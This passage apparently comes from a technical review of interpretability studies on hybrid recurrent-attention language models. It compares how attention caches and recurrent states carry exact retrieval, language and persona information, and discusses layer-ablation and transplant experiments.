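In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one Address block guides three readers because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer, and different blocks guide different readers. The 27-billion-parameter model loses no accuracy without its five Address blocks, yet when they point to another key, its answer changes to match in 98% of cases. Size alone doesn't explain this redundancy, because the 35B-A3B model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, depends heavily on its Address blocks.

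### What each memory carries forward

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) run a hybrid model on a context, erase either its attention cache or its recurrent state (including the convolution's stored inputs), and then have it continue with a question. They apply this method, called split-prefill, to four tasks. Two require exact retrieval from a dictionary or a list. In the other two, the context tells the model to answer in a certain language or describes a persona such as a pirate.

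| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| List position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The same division appears in both models, even though Falcon-H1 runs its recurrent and attention parts side by side in every layer and adds their outputs.

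A model never has a full cache and an empty state in normal use, so some of these failures could be side effects of the intervention. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. The cache and the state each came from a real text, although the combination was still artificial. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, both models gave the value from the cache's context in the language requested in the state's context.

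The cache can contain an instruction that the model fails to follow. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B correctly named the requested language, in English, in 90% of trials but rarely answered in that language. With only the state, models confused related words. After a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model might report that "sleep" was also on it. Qwen3.5-4B made this error with related words in 87% of trials and with unrelated words in 10%. The state seems to preserve the general meaning of a list better than its exact items.

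The division is less clean in some larger models. Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction 41% of the time with only the state and 25% with only the cache. When given combined memories from two contexts, it got both the value and the language right in about 72% of cases.

Afendulev and colleagues also warn of a software problem that could invalidate similar experiments. Many implementations ignore a restored recurrent state, without giving an error, if the question arrives as several tokens at once. The model then behaves as if it had never read the context, which looks like evidence that the state is empty. In one model, restoring the state did not change any logits until the researchers fed in the question one token at a time.

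### Do the accounts conflict?

Both studies find that attention does the exact lookup. They seem to disagree about what recurrence does. Zeng and colleagues report that it helps direct retrieval, while Afendulev and colleagues report that it mainly controls the style of the answer.

Most of this disagreement comes from when the two groups intervened. Afendulev and colleagues erased or exchanged the state after the dictionary but before the question, when it couldn't yet contain the requested key. With only the cache left, the recurrent layers still processed the question from an empty state, so they could build a query for the reader. Zeng and colleagues exchanged states after the question. The 89% accuracy with only the cache is about what one would expect if the Address block needs the question but not the dictionary. Exchanging states at both points in the same model would test this explanation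 directly.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect the two layer types to work together. It defines a task that combines retrieval with parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even). With limited numerical precision, a hybrid can solve the task using a constant number of intermediate tokens. Attention alone needs more tokens as the input grows, and Gated DeltaNet alone can't solve the task because its state is too small. The proof concerns what these architectures can compute, and trained models may not use the advantage.

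Researchers still disagree about whether the recurrent state can serve as a memory that the model searches by key. Afendulev and colleagues deny that it can for exact retrieval. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath find limited evidence that it can in other hybrids.

Their questions require two steps. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must identify Alice as the owner and then look up her location. The researchers copied the last token's residual vector from one story into another that placed Alice somewhere else. If the vector carries "Alice", the model should favour her location in the second story. In the hybrids Nemotron-H and Granite-H, this effect was strongest just before the last attention layer and disappeared after it. Exchanging the outputs of selected recurrent layers before that point also shifted part of the lookup to another person.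 So recurrent layers can carry a key the model has inferred as well as one stated in the question.

Kale and colleagues then tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer by replacing their states with states from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations. In four of seven hybrids, the replacement raised the odds of Alice's new location against her old one by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The factor was 2.7 in Nemotron-H, compared with 1.06 when the swap involved two locations that the question did not concern.

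These effects did not change the model's first choice under normal conditions, because attention had already put the right answer well ahead. Tests that count correct answers, like those of Afendulev and colleagues, could easily miss them. The ability is also inconsistent. Nemotron-H showed it for places but not for numbers, and one 9-billion-parameter model showed it even though the larger model NVIDIA derived that model from did not. Attention therefore does most of the exact lookup in these models, as the simpler view holds, but recurrent layers also direct that lookup and sometimes add to it.

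### Removing all layers of one type

A cruder way to compare recurrence and attention is to remove every layer of one type. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) did this in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Removing the 18 recurrent layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337, a factor of about 35,200. Removing the 6 attention layers instead raised it to 625, a factor of 82.

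The comparison removes three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, and it also removes each recurrent layer's feed-forward layer, so it doesn't show that recurrence matters hundreds of times more than attention. The perplexity of 268,337 is what a model would get by guessing uniformly among that many tokens. The model has lost nearly all its ability to predict text, so this result can't be used to identify a particular function of the recurrent layers.

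The controls in the same study weaken the conclusion further. Removing 18 random layers raised perplexity even more than removing the 18 recurrent ones, to an average of about 1.7 million. In five trials that removed six random layers, the one that included layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is less than the 625 for removing attention. Much of the apparent importance of recurrence may therefore come from layer 0, which belongs to the Encode block. Removing six random layers from a small pure transformer also raised its perplexity by a factor of about 640,000, so increases this large can occur without recurrence.

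On the MMLU benchmark, however, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 25.0% without its recurrent layers and 21.4% without its attention layers, both close to what guessing would give. On grade-school mathematics, it scored zero in both cases.

Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison, because Borobia and colleagues could remove either the recurrent part or the attention part of every layer while keeping the other part and the feed-forward computation. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing the recurrent part raised perplexity by a factor of 53, and removing attention raised it by a factor of 3.2. This is better evidence that the model relies more on recurrence for ordinary text. It doesn't show what the recurrence does, since losing the ability to store names, build queries or maintain a language could each contribute to the increase.

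When layers were removed one at a time from Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing attention layer 15 caused the largest average drop on two multiple-choice tests, followed by recurrent layer 0. Zeng and colleagues independently identified layer 15 as the first reader in this model and layer 0 as the essential part of its Encode block. The agreement suggests that their circuit matters beyond small dictionaries, though neither study tested whether the model uses it on those tests.

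### Sparse features in a hybrid circuit

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published circuit in a hybrid model whose nodes are sparse features. Some of the parts needed to build one exist, including Young's WriteSAE dictionaries for the recurrent states of Qwen3.5 and the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues fitted to its residual stream. The circuits in this section consist of larger units, such as the Address block, which contains three layers in Qwen3.5 and up to nine in Granite 4.0-H.

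One could start by training a sparse autoencoder on the Address block's output at the last token. Zeng and colleagues transplanted this entire output, which may contain much besides the key. One could instead transplant only the features that represent "mango" and check whether the reader's attention moves to that entry. This would show which part of the output directs the lookup.

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold attention weights fixed, so they could show "wood" passing from the dictionary to the answer but omit the Address block that selected it. The gradient method of Marks and colleagues lets attention weights change, so it could include the Address block's effect on that selection.
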